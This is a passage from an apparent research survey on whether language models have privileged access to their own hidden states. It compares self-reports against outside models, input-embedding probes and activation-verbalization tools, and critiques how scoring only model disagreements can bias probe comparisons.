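Outside models also struggle because they have to learn how to read Llama-3.1-8B's features before they can explain them. The meaning of each of the 4,096 numbers in Llama's hidden states is particular to Llama, and another network can represent the same information with different numbers in different positions. Qwen3-8B's near-zero similarity may therefore mean only that it arranges the same information differently. Belinda Li argues that this favours self-explanation, because a model can reuse the machinery it already has for understanding language, while an outside explainer also has to learn an alignment between the two networks.

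Alignment made a large difference for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Its hidden states contain 8,192 numbers, so Li and colleagues added a projection, a grid of weights that converts each of the target's 4,096-number vectors to that length. Each of the target's layers had its own projection, for a total of about a billion weights. The model scored 63.9 when the projections started out random and 74.1 when the researchers first trained them to turn the target's hidden states into the large model's hidden states for the same text. The alignment reduced the self-advantage from 12.3 points to 2.1. The random start was an especially weak baseline because the training that followed could adjust the projections only through small low-rank updates.

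*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports that a model can learn to interpret its own activations through an adapter with only a few thousand parameters.

Learning the alignment takes data and training compute, but applying it takes hardly any compute per question. Converting one vector takes about 67 million operations, less than 0.1% of what a 70-billion-parameter model uses to process one token. Spread over millions of questions, the data and compute used to learn the alignment become negligible, so the fair comparison is with an outsider that has already learned it.

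The handicap is much larger when training examples are scarce. With 0.8% of the training features, or 1,024 per layer, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on unseen features (roughly 54 points) and Qwen3-8B reached 35% (roughly 25 points). Qwen scored lower than a method that copied the label of the most similar training feature, which scored about 32. Li and colleagues conclude that self-explanation needs less data, which matters because good labels are expensive. But they did not measure how quickly Llama-3-8B learns. It has almost the same activations as the target, so it would probably learn about as fast.

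Outside models also had difficulty reading whole hidden states, because the explainers had trained only on individual features. Qwen scored 21.1 on this task, while even a Llama-3.1-8B without explainer training scored 43.3 on its own hidden states, counting the best of five attempts. An outside model that has learned to read one kind of vector from another model may still be unable to read a different kind.

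### Patching and removing hints

Difficulty in reading vectors can't explain all the self-advantages that Li and colleagues found. Their second experiment used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's processing of one text with its processing of another. For example, while the target reads "Paris is the capital of", the experimenters insert hidden states from its reading of "Rome is the capital of" and check whether its answer changes to Italy. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and what it will be.

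When Qwen3-8B was the target, it got 64.0% of these predictions completely right and Llama-3.1-8B got 54.1%. When Llama was the target, it got 48.6% completely right and Qwen got 41.7%. Averaging the two gaps to allow for differences in general ability gives a self-advantage of 8.4 percentage points.

The researchers also trained a version of the Qwen explainer that never saw the inserted vector. It got 59.9% right, almost 6 points more than Llama did with the vector. If the vector could help Llama no more than it helps Qwen, Llama's trouble reading it accounts for at most about 4 points of the 10-point gap. The rest may come from the ordinary text of the question, since Qwen is better placed than Llama to predict how Qwen would complete a sentence about Paris.

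A third experiment used no vectors. The target saw a multiple-choice question followed by a hint such as "Hint: The answer is B", and the explainer predicted how the target's answer would change without the hint. Qwen predicted itself with 83.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted Qwen with 58.1%. Llama predicted itself with 63.8% accuracy, while Qwen predicted Llama with 56.7%. The average self-advantage is 16.2 points, and the interface handicap can't explain any of it. Similarity still could, because Li and colleagues included no close relative of the target in the patching or hint experiments.

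In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how a close relative, its own original version, would respond if a hint were removed. The training penalised the model for changing its own answers, but its behaviour still drifted slightly. Its explanations then matched its new behaviour about 88% of the time and the original behaviour, which it had been trained to explain, only 78.5% of the time.

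To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the drifted model's behaviour and on correct explanations of that behaviour. This copy explained the drifted model with 78.5% accuracy, about 10 points less than the drifted model achieved. The copy was the same size and read the same questions, so it used about as much computation to answer. It also had better training labels, because they described the drifted model itself, while the drifted model had learned only from explanations of its earlier version.

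This is the strongest evidence here that a self-advantage can persist when the baseline is a close relative of the target. The advantage probably comes from self-simulation, because a twin that simulates itself will be wrong wherever its own answer differs from the target's. Results from inside the network are consistent with this. When Guo and colleagues patched hidden states at different places in the drifted model, the effects on its answers and on its explanations correlated at 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, which explained its original version better than it explained itself.

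The advantage still doesn't meet the equal-compute definition. The hint comes after the question, so a third party that uses caching can get the exact answer by running the target with and without the hint, which takes fewer tokens than asking for an explanation.

### Likeness as a rival explanation or a form of access

Song and colleagues treat similarity between models as an alternative explanation to introspection. If a sibling model predicts the target as well as the target predicts itself, they see no reason to conclude that the target has access to its own states. They acknowledge that training might produce an effect that their untrained models lacked, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that it can.

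In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts their evidence but still holds that a model has privileged access to its learned abstractions, the concepts and categories through which it processes text. On this view, the access works through similarity. A similar model does equally well because it learned nearly the same abstractions, while a dissimilar one has to reconstruct them from examples. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to a model's current internal states.

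The feature experiments fit his account well. Llama-3.1-8B has something that Qwen3-8B lacks, and Qwen needs many examples to make up for it. But a word processor can also open its own files without a converter, and we wouldn't call that self-knowledge. Llama's advantage is useful because it saves data and training, whether or not it counts as "access".

The value of a model's own explanations to an overseer depends on which related models are available. A developer usually has earlier versions of the model and can train one of them to explain the current version. That could be safer than relying on self-reports if the developer suspects that recent training has made the model less honest. An outside auditor of a closed model may have only unrelated models to work with, and could save a lot of training by using the target's own explanations.

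## Testing whether the input alone is enough

A predictor far simpler than a language model can sometimes match the accuracy of a self-report. A linear probe on input embeddings uses only information about which words are in the question, and running it takes about one four-millionth of the compute of a self-report. If the probe predicts some fact about the target's hidden states as well as the target does, the target's accuracy is not evidence of privileged access.

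### Building the probe

For a text of $n$ tokens, the probe averages the input embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the vectors the model starts from, and applies one set of weights:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} e_t + b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The experimenter learns $v$ and $b$ from labelled examples. Averaging discards word order, so the probe receives the same input for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog".

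Researchers often teach the target what a label means by putting labelled examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. The probe should then train on the same number of examples. Both sides need the same labels, so producing them doesn't affect the compute comparison. Training the probe for a hundred passes through 400 examples takes under a billion operations, while an 8-billion-parameter model uses 16 billion to process a single token. The probe is therefore within the compute limit from the first question.

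If one label is much more common than the others, the experimenter should train the probe on equal numbers of each, so that it can't score better by favouring the common one. The experimenter should also balance the test set or report the majority-class score, which is the score from always predicting the most common label. With only a few hundred examples, the score depends on which ones land in the training set. Repeating the experiment over many random splits shows how much the score varies. All versions of a question must be on the same side of each split, or the probe can memorise the answer instead of predicting it.

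### Why text can reveal a hidden state

A probe could predict a label computed from hidden states it never sees, because those hidden states are themselves computed from the text. If $h(x)$ is the hidden state for text $x$, and the label is $g(h(x))$ for some function $g$, then the label depends only on $x$ and the model's fixed weights.

Singh and colleagues require that the labels in a test of introspection not be recoverable from the input alone. Taken literally, this rules out every label based on a model's undisturbed hidden states, since a third party with the weights could run the model on the input and compute the label. The requirement makes sense only if the third party's computation is limited, as in Song and colleagues' definition.

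Many labels can be predicted without running the model. Two sentences in the dataset that Singh and colleagues used differ only in whether a parent tells a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". Hidden states that distinguish moral from immoral acts will differ between the two sentences, but so will the average of the input embeddings.

### Reporting a direction in the hidden states

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a readout of it. They showed Llama and Qwen models first-person sentences about moral and immoral acts, each with a label of 0 or 1. They computed each label by averaging the model's hidden states over the sentence and measuring how far the average lay along a chosen direction. The model then had to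 predict the label of a new sentence.

Ji-An and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden states to find the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. They also used principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most, ranked by how much of the variation each accounts for. Llama-3.1-8B's predictions improved with more examples. They were best for the morality direction, and better for high-ranking components than for low-ranking ones. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity, but said they were not claiming to have found abilities beyond those seen in ordinary in-context learning.

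Ordinary in-context learning could also explain a model's success on the morality direction, since the model only has to notice which label goes with the immoral sentences. Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by randomly shuffling the moral labels before training the classifier. The classifier still found a direction in the hidden states, but it was no longer related to morality. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy then fell close to the majority-class score, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama and a Qwen model did no better.

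For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained input probes on 100 to 400 examples and compared them with Llama's predictions from the same number of examples in its prompt. The probes matched or beat Llama with a tiny fraction of the computation, so the self-reports clearly failed this test. A component may well track something as superficial as sentence length.

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to shift their hidden states towards a given label. The models did this best when they could write their own sentence, but Singh and colleagues point out that this may only show that models can control what they write. That explanation fits less well when the sentence was fixed in advance, although the effect was then much smaller. Even with a fixed sentence, the model still processes the instruction and examples, which could shift its hidden states without any monitoring.

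### Conflicts between stored and supplied facts

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied questions that come with a false answer. In one prompt, they cite an anonymous Reddit post for the claim that the official language of Mistretta, a town in Sicily, is Russian, and then ask what the official language is. The fact the model has stored competes with the false claim in the prompt.

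To measure how strongly a model represents each answer, the researchers let it reason about the question and saved its hidden states. They inserted each state in place of the "x" in a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x" and checked whether the model went on to name the answer. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of states for which the model named it, which the researchers sorted into low, middle and high.

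Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then gave the model 30 labelled questions, ten from each class, and asked it to predict the labels of other questions without reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B got between 42% and 54% right; random guessing would get 33%. The researchers call this "supportive evidence" of self-monitoring and say that confirming a separate monitoring mechanism would require studying the network's internals.

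Singh and colleagues trained probes on the input embeddings of two names, the subject of the question and the false answer. In the example, the probe's input would be the embeddings of "Mistretta" and "Russian", with no sign that anyone had made a claim about either. The table compares the probes' accuracy with that of the self-reports, on the original test questions and on a test set with equal numbers of each label.

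| Model and answer | Self-report | Input probe | Self-report, balanced | Input probe, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stored | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama, supplied | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, stored | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, supplied | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The balanced columns are the ones to trust. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also report macro-F1, a score that gives each class equal weight, and put it at 0.17 to 0.24 for a predictor that always gives the most common label. If that label makes up a share $m$ of the questions, the predictor's macro-F1 over three classes is

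$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2m}{1+m}.$$

A score of 0.24 means that $m$ is about 0.56, so in at least one of the four rows, always giving the same label would be about as accurate as the best predictor in the unbalanced columns. But the models' macro-F1 scores, from 0.40 to 0.46, show that they weren't just giving the same label every time.

The probes lead in every row, but they may have had two advantages. They trained on 450 examples, while the models had 30. Each extra label also took hundreds of patched runs for every token of the model's reasoning, so the probe isn't compute-matched unless that compute is spread over a very large number of questions.

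The second advantage depends on how the examples were split between training and test. The 900 examples appear to be 300 questions in three versions each, which differ only in where the false claim comes from. Singh and colleagues describe dividing the examples at random. Unless they kept all versions of a question together, about three-quarters of the test examples had another version in the training set, with the same two names. The probe could then have scored well partly by remembering training examples. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues avoided this overlap by using different names in their examples and their test. This re-test is therefore weaker than the one on principal components. It is worth repeating with 30 training examples and with all versions of each test question kept out of training.

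In one control, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took the examples from different kinds of prompt than the test questions. Accuracy fell only from 0.47 to 0.45, so the models weren't just reacting to words like "Reddit". But this control can't detect a model that relies on the names. They also picked 356 questions on which Gemma's score was far from zero and Llama's was closer to it, and found that each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. However, a general habit of giving labels typical of itself could have helped each model. Scoring an input probe on the same 356 questions would show how much of the advantage the names explain.

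Another experiment kept the text fixed and inserted a hidden state that encoded the false answer. Gemma then rated that answer's dominance as high 47% of the time, up from 17%. An input probe's output would not have changed, because the text was the same, so Gemma's rating depends on hidden states. Singh and colleagues reply that a model estimating dominance from the names would show the same shift, because the insertion changes its representation of one of the names. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing could explain the shift.

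The label also doesn't match the report, because it describes hidden states from a run in which the model reasoned, while the model reports without reasoning. Those states don't exist when the model answers, so it has to predict them.

### What a match leaves open

A model can match an input probe's accuracy without solving the task the way the probe did, just as two students can get the same mark when one calculates the answers and the other recognises the questions. An experimenter could add the model's report to the probe's input and see whether predictions improve. If they do, the report contains information that the probe couldn't extract from the words alone. An overseer who only wants the label can use the probe in either case.

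Beating the probe is weak evidence for access, because the probe can't use grammar or general knowledge. The next baseline should be another language model given the same text and the same labelled examples.

### Labels that the input cannot reveal

Random relabelling is one way to make labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, but such labels may be too arbitrary for a model to report. A direction fitted to them may play no part in what the model does. It may also fall under the exclusion that Song and colleagues allow for very low-level states.

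There may also be too few examples for the model to learn the label. Suppose the hidden states varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, and a simple learner had direct access to them. If it averaged 400 labelled examples to estimate the direction, it would classify new ones with about 58% accuracy. With as many examples as dimensions, it would reach about 71%. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so these figures are only a guide. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with more examples than dimensions, using a Qwen model that accepts very long prompts, and its accuracy on the shuffled labels stayed low. Experimenters should still run a probe on the hidden states with the same examples. If the probe also fails, the model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks access to its hidden states.

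Another approach changes the hidden state and leaves the text alone. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Zilu Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to report how active a particular neuron was at a particular token. The reports correlated well with the true values on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one, which no reader of the text could predict. For neurons in late layers, the reports tracked the new value only at the end of the text. The model had learned to infer the neuron's usual value from other signals, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

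Training on randomly replaced values fixed much of this. It also made reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, but it did not generalize to neurons or layers left out of the training. Tang and colleagues count a model as faithful only if it reports both natural and replaced values correctly, because a model that succeeds only on replaced values may just be detecting a disturbance.

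A label that is hidden from readers of the text may still be easy to find in the activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its hidden states on one of them, and asked it which one. The text gives no clue, so an input-only predictor would be right one time in nine. Early in the model's training, a probe on the hidden states at layer 24 of 64 found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was still at chance. By the end of training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Before training, when the weights were random, the probe was still right 37.2% of the time.

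The comparison was not matched on data, because the probe had 288 labelled trials and the model had none. But the probe needs only about 39% of a forward pass per question, so after about 185 questions it would have saved as much computation as its training trials used. For an overseer who can read activations, the probe is the better tool. Rubin and colleagues note that the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same signal when it answers.

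### Tools that put activations into words

Researchers have also built tools that describe a model's hidden states in ordinary language, usually with a second language model. These descriptions, too, may only restate the text the first model was reading. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions like which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into another run, as in the belief-dominance measure, while LIT first trains a model to answer questions about inserted states. The baseline was the same model given the original text and no hidden states. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

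Millicent Li and colleagues then built a test whose answers the input text didn't reveal. They trained a target model on biographies of invented people and asked the tools about those people. LIT identified the country of origin 72% of the time when the names hinted at the answers, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the names. In a third version, with made-up names and made-up facts, both tools scored zero.

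The tools may have done poorly partly because the facts were hard to find in the hidden states. In a larger version with at most ten possible answers per question, an ordinary probe got only 18% to 38% right. A reversed test gives clearer evidence against the tools. When the describing model had learned the biographies and the target had not, LIT still named the right favourite food 45% of the time, so those answers must have come from the describing model.

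In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues used a text-only baseline on a harder question, whether a given edit to a prompt would change the target's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 made predictions from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading the target's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, even though using them took extra computation. The tools' outputs often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other.

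One of those tools was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes an activation in words, a second reconstructs the activation from the description, and the two train together. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read such descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document.

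But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either when given only the document. The information was in the text, but Qwen couldn't report it when asked. Bazzani and Mossing make the same point and recommend choosing attributes that the model under study can't reliably report.

The descriptions also took far more computation than a direct answer. For each blog post, the tool wrote eight descriptions of each of eight activations, at up to 150 tokens per description, or up to 9,600 tokens in total. A compute-matched baseline would let Qwen write that much about the post before guessing the blogger's age.

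## Predicting whether the target will answer correctly

A model's confidence in its own answers is probably its most useful self-report in practice. A system that can tell when a model is likely to be wrong can decline to answer or pass the question to a better model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) argued that large models can themselves estimate how likely their answers are to be correct.

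"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" studied two estimates. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone. A 52-billion-parameter model trained to estimate P(IK) on the trivia dataset TriviaQA reached an AUC of 0.864. When the model was asked which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%, and this rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

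A reader could have made both estimates, since the question is obscure and the article contains the answer. Kadavath and colleagues recognised that P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is, so they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. On 1,476 questions in the TriviaQA test set, exactly one of the two models answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right.

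This difference could still come from the training labels, which any model could learn from. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each model on both models' records. A and B predicted A's success equally well, with an AUC of 0.863. B predicted its own success with an AUC of 0.872, while A predicted B's with 0.846. The researchers called these results "mixed but encouraging". The comparison is effectively compute-matched, because the two networks have the same architecture and read the same questions.

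### Showing or hiding the answer

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Hanqi Xiao and colleagues made the same comparison with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 records of one target's answers to MMLU exam questions, marked correct or incorrect, and tested it on about 3,500 more. The training settings were the same and the models differ in size by only 3%, so they must have used similar amounts of computation, although the researchers did not count operations.

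When both models could read Llama's answer, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether it was correct. Qwen's accuracy was 84.4% and its AUC was 0.875, compared with 80.7% and 0.788 for Llama. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, as it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%.

A predictor that sees the answer can check it. If the target has written that the capital of Australia is Sydney, anyone who knows that it is Canberra can predict that the answer is wrong, without knowing anything about the target. The target is unlikely to catch the error, because whatever led it to write "Sydney" will probably also lead it to approve "Sydney". Another model gets partly different questions wrong, so it can catch some of the target's mistakes. In a test of five models without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every model's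 correctness, and it predicted the correctness of each of the other four better than its own.

Qwen's better result is therefore weak evidence about whether Llama has information about itself. To test that, Xiao and colleagues hid the answers and asked each model to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Qwen's predictions were 78.2% accurate and Llama's were 77.6% accurate.

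However, these accuracies are uninformative because always predicting "correct" would score 78.3%. The table therefore lists the AUCs from four comparisons with hidden answers, along with the average of the two self-advantages in each pair.

| Models | Source | Each predicting itself | Each predicted by the other | Average self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Kadavath and colleagues | 0.863, 0.872 | 0.863, 0.846 | +0.013 |
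| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | Xiao and colleagues | 0.763, 0.747 | 0.732, 0.753 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | Xiao and colleagues | 0.730, 0.728 | 0.737, 0.703 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | Xiao and colleagues | 0.719, 0.756 | 0.751, 0.714 | +0.005 |

All four averages are slightly positive, although Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. With about 3,500 test questions, each of their AUCs has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the averages could easily be positive by chance. If there is a real advantage, it is about 0.01, too small to matter to an overseer.

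Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, also recommend predicting before the answer exists. They argue that judging a finished answer is closer to reading comprehension than to self-awareness. They add that the question alone contains plenty of clues, which a predictor can learn to use from past results. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the topic predicts its success. On a question with two options, even a guess has a 50% chance of being right. Some datasets list only one of several right answers, such as physics for Daniel Bernoulli's field, and mark the others as mistakes.

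Seo and colleagues estimate how much of a predictor's score comes from such clues and subtract it. Comparing the target with an outside model similarly helps account for these clues, since the outside model can learn them from the same labels.

### Learning from many models' records

If models predict their own correctness no better than other models do, a developer might as well train one predictor for all of them. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models at once, with each model's name in the prompt. When this general predictor could read the answers, its average AUC was 0.041 higher than that of eight separate copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on one model's record. With the answers hidden, its accuracy was still 2 points higher.

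The smaller model also beat Llama3-70B at predicting Llama3-70B's correctness when both could read the answers, with an AUC of 0.849 against 0.788 for a Llama3-70B trained to predict itself. The smaller model is unlikely to know more about the subjects, so it must have learned something useful from the other models' records.

The general predictor also takes less computation to train and run. It trained on eight times as many examples as Llama, but Llama has almost nine times as many parameters, so by the earlier estimate for low-rank fine-tuning, the general predictor used about 9% less computation in training. Answering each question takes about a ninth as much. Producing labels from eight models takes more computation than producing them from one, but even if all seven extra models were as large as the largest in the study, the savings would offset the difference after about 80,000 questions.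 This is a rare case in which an outsider beats a trained self-report while using less computation.

Much of what the general predictor learned also applies to models absent from its training records. On one such model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, its AUC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. Zeng and colleagues point out that when another model's data trains a predictor as well as the target's own data does, general patterns may be enough for the task.

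The predictor adapted less well to new questions. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the TriviaQA-trained predictor. Recalibrating it on 5% of TriviaQA removed most of this error.

### Probes on the target and its peers

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that comparisons like these hide a real self-advantage, so they looked for it in hidden states. They saved the target's hidden states at the last token before its answer to each question, then trained a linear probe on them to predict whether the answer would be correct. They also trained probes on other models' hidden states to predict whether the target's answer would be correct.

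The targets were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and each also served as an outsider for the other two. A fourth outsider, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns text into vectors for search and doesn't answer questions. Three datasets test factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The measure was the self-probe's AUC minus the best outside probe's AUC.

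Under Song and colleagues' definition, the self-probe counts as a third party, since nobody asks the target anything. The experiment can show that the target's hidden states contain information about its success that other models' hidden states lack, but the target might still be unable to report that information.

The comparison nearly matches compute. All four networks have 7 to 9 billion parameters and process each question once, and the probes learn from the same labels. The self-probe takes less computation only if the target is answering the question anyway.

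On the full test sets, the target's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage. On factual questions, for two of the three targets, the self-probe was slightly better than the embedding model and about as good as the best peer. Gemma was the exception, but its hidden states were also unusually good at predicting the other models' success, so they may just represent questions better. On mathematics questions, both the peers and the embedding model matched the self-probe.

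Ashuach and colleagues propose that agreement between the models explains the tie. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If Llama's hidden states contain a signal that Llama will answer correctly, a probe can use it to predict Gemma's success and be right most of the time, even without information about Gemma.

To remove this substitute, they trained the probes on all the questions but scored them only on those that only one of the target and the outsider answered correctly. The self-probe now did better on all nine combinations of a target and a factual dataset, and every difference was statistically significant. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave the same result. In mathematics, the self-probe still had no advantage.

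The advantage on factual questions first appeared about 25% to 40% of the way through the network and grew towards the end. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the advantage comes from retrieving facts from memory, which differs from model to model.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen-3-32B added as a target and outsider. The full test sets again showed no reliable self-advantage. Where the models disagreed, the advantage averaged over layers was between 0.015 and 0.034 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and was significant for all four targets. On Mintaka, the advantage was significant only for Llama, and Qwen-3-32B had none.

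Another control tested how much the probes depend on the subject of a question. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, listed after the words "This text discusses", and trained probes on the target's hidden states for that text. These probes recovered 54% of the original score's margin over chance (0.5) on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 76% on MATH. They did no better than chance on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, since one can tell little about how hard the arithmetic is from a phrase like "savings account".

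The control shows that familiar subjects account for much of what the self-probe detects. It doesn't show whether those subjects are familiar to the target in particular or to language models generally. Running the outside models on the same lists of names and nouns would help distinguish these two possibilities.

### What selecting disagreements does to the scores

Scoring only the disagreements creates its own problem. The following argument and calculations do not come from Ashuach and colleagues.

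When the target and the outsider have opposite results, any sign that the outsider will succeed is a sign that the target will fail. Suppose that two models agree on 80% of questions and that a probe on the outsider's hidden states perfectly predicts whether the outsider will succeed. If the same predictions are used for the target, they are right on 80% of all questions but on 0% of the disagreements, where a coin toss would get 50%. Removing the agreements therefore makes information about the outsider's success misleading about the target's, which can push the outsider baseline below chance.

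Ashuach and colleagues noticed this relationship when they designed the training. They avoided training on disagreements alone because a probe could then have learned to reverse the outsider's signal. But a probe trained on all the questions learns that the target tends to succeed when the outsider does, and the test contains only questions on which one succeeds and the other fails.

The handicap can produce a self-advantage even if the target's hidden states contain nothing private. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, independently of the other, so the two agree on 82% of questions. The target's hidden states reveal only whether a question is easy, which anyone could know. The self-probe is right on 90% of all questions, but on only 50% of the disagreements, because either model is equally likely to be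 the one that succeeded. An outside probe that reads only the outsider's own success, the only private information in this example, gets 0% of the disagreements right. The self-probe therefore leads by 50 points on the disagreements.

A real outside probe would have a smaller handicap, because hidden states also contain information about difficulty. If a probe could perfectly separate difficulty from the outsider's own success, it would learn to ignore the outsider's success. The size of the handicap depends on how much the two are mixed together, which nobody has measured.

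The published figures allow a partial check. Alongside each difference in AUC, Ashuach and colleagues report what share of the distance to a perfect score the self-probe closed. If $S$ is the self-probe's AUC and $E$ is the best outside probe's, that share is

$$g = \frac{S - E}{1 - E}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = 1 - \frac{S - E}{g}.$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference on the disagreements is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%, so the outside score is about 0.50 and the self-probe score is about 0.53. The table shows this case and three others from the version of the experiment that included Qwen-3-32B. Rounding in the published figures makes the Llama scores uncertain by about 0.05 and the others by about 0.01.

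| Target and dataset | Questions | Layers | Outside probe | Self-probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | All | Average | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | Disagreements | Average | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | Disagreements | Best | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Llama, MATH | Disagreements | Average | 0.39 | 0.38 |

With the best layer, the outside probe for Gemma falls slightly below chance, which is what a reversed signal would produce. This handicap may be larger than the drop below chance, because useful information about the target could be offsetting part of it. So the 0.08 difference can't be split cleanly into the target's private information and the outsider's handicap.

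The Llama figures show that selecting only questions on which the two models disagree can reverse a self-probe's ranking too. Both probes give higher scores to the questions Llama got wrong. This would happen if the other model were much better at mathematics. A stronger model fails mainly on hard questions, so the questions that only Llama answered correctly are mostly hard, while those it alone got wrong include many easier ones. A probe's score on this subset therefore doesn't measure how well it predicts success in general.

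Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that the questions the models disagree on are simply harder, near the limit of what the models know. They answer that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes lost a lot and the self-probes kept an advantage. For Gemma on TriviaQA, however, both lost a lot, about 0.23 for the outside probe and about 0.22 for the self-probe. More importantly, their answer rules out only a change that affects both probes equally. A reversed signal from the outsider would hurt the outside probe in particular, which is the pattern they found.

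The growth of the advantage in later layers doesn't settle the matter either. If a target's hidden states come to reflect its own memory as it processes a question, an outsider's hidden states come to reflect the outsider's memory in the same way, so the outsider's handicap should also grow with depth.

Part of the conclusion still holds. The handicap exists only if the outsider's hidden states contain information about the outsider's own success. A positive difference is therefore evidence that at least one of the two models has such information, though not necessarily the target. Ashuach and colleagues found differences for every pair among three models, so probably at least two of the three have it. The self-probes also scored above 0.5 on the factual disagreements, at roughly 0.53 to 0.61 with the best layer. Shared difficulty helps little there, so the probes must have detected something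 that distinguishes the target. Part of that could be public information, such as the target's strength in one subject.

This reading would explain the contrast with mathematics. A model can begin to retrieve a fact while it reads the question, but it solves a MATH problem over many tokens of written reasoning. At the end of the question, neither the target's hidden states nor the outsider's would reveal much about whether that reasoning will succeed, so a probe on the target would have little private information to give it an advantage over a probe on the outsider.

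On the full test sets, a peer of similar size predicted the target's success about as well as the target's own hidden states did. The problem with selection doesn't affect this result, which matters more to an overseer because real questions include the ones on which models agree.

### A pool of models as the outsider

The simplest repair is to select the questions with one outside model and use another as the baseline. For example, an experimenter could take the questions on which Gemma and Llama disagree and use Qwen's hidden states to predict Gemma's result. In the example with easy and hard questions, a probe that reads only Qwen's own success would score 50% on these questions instead of 0%, because Qwen's success would be unrelated to which of the other two succeeded. A self-probe that beat the Qwen probe would need information specific to Gemma. Ashuach and colleagues already have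 the data for this test. It would work less well if Qwen tended to fail on the same questions as Llama, since part of the outside probe's handicap would return.

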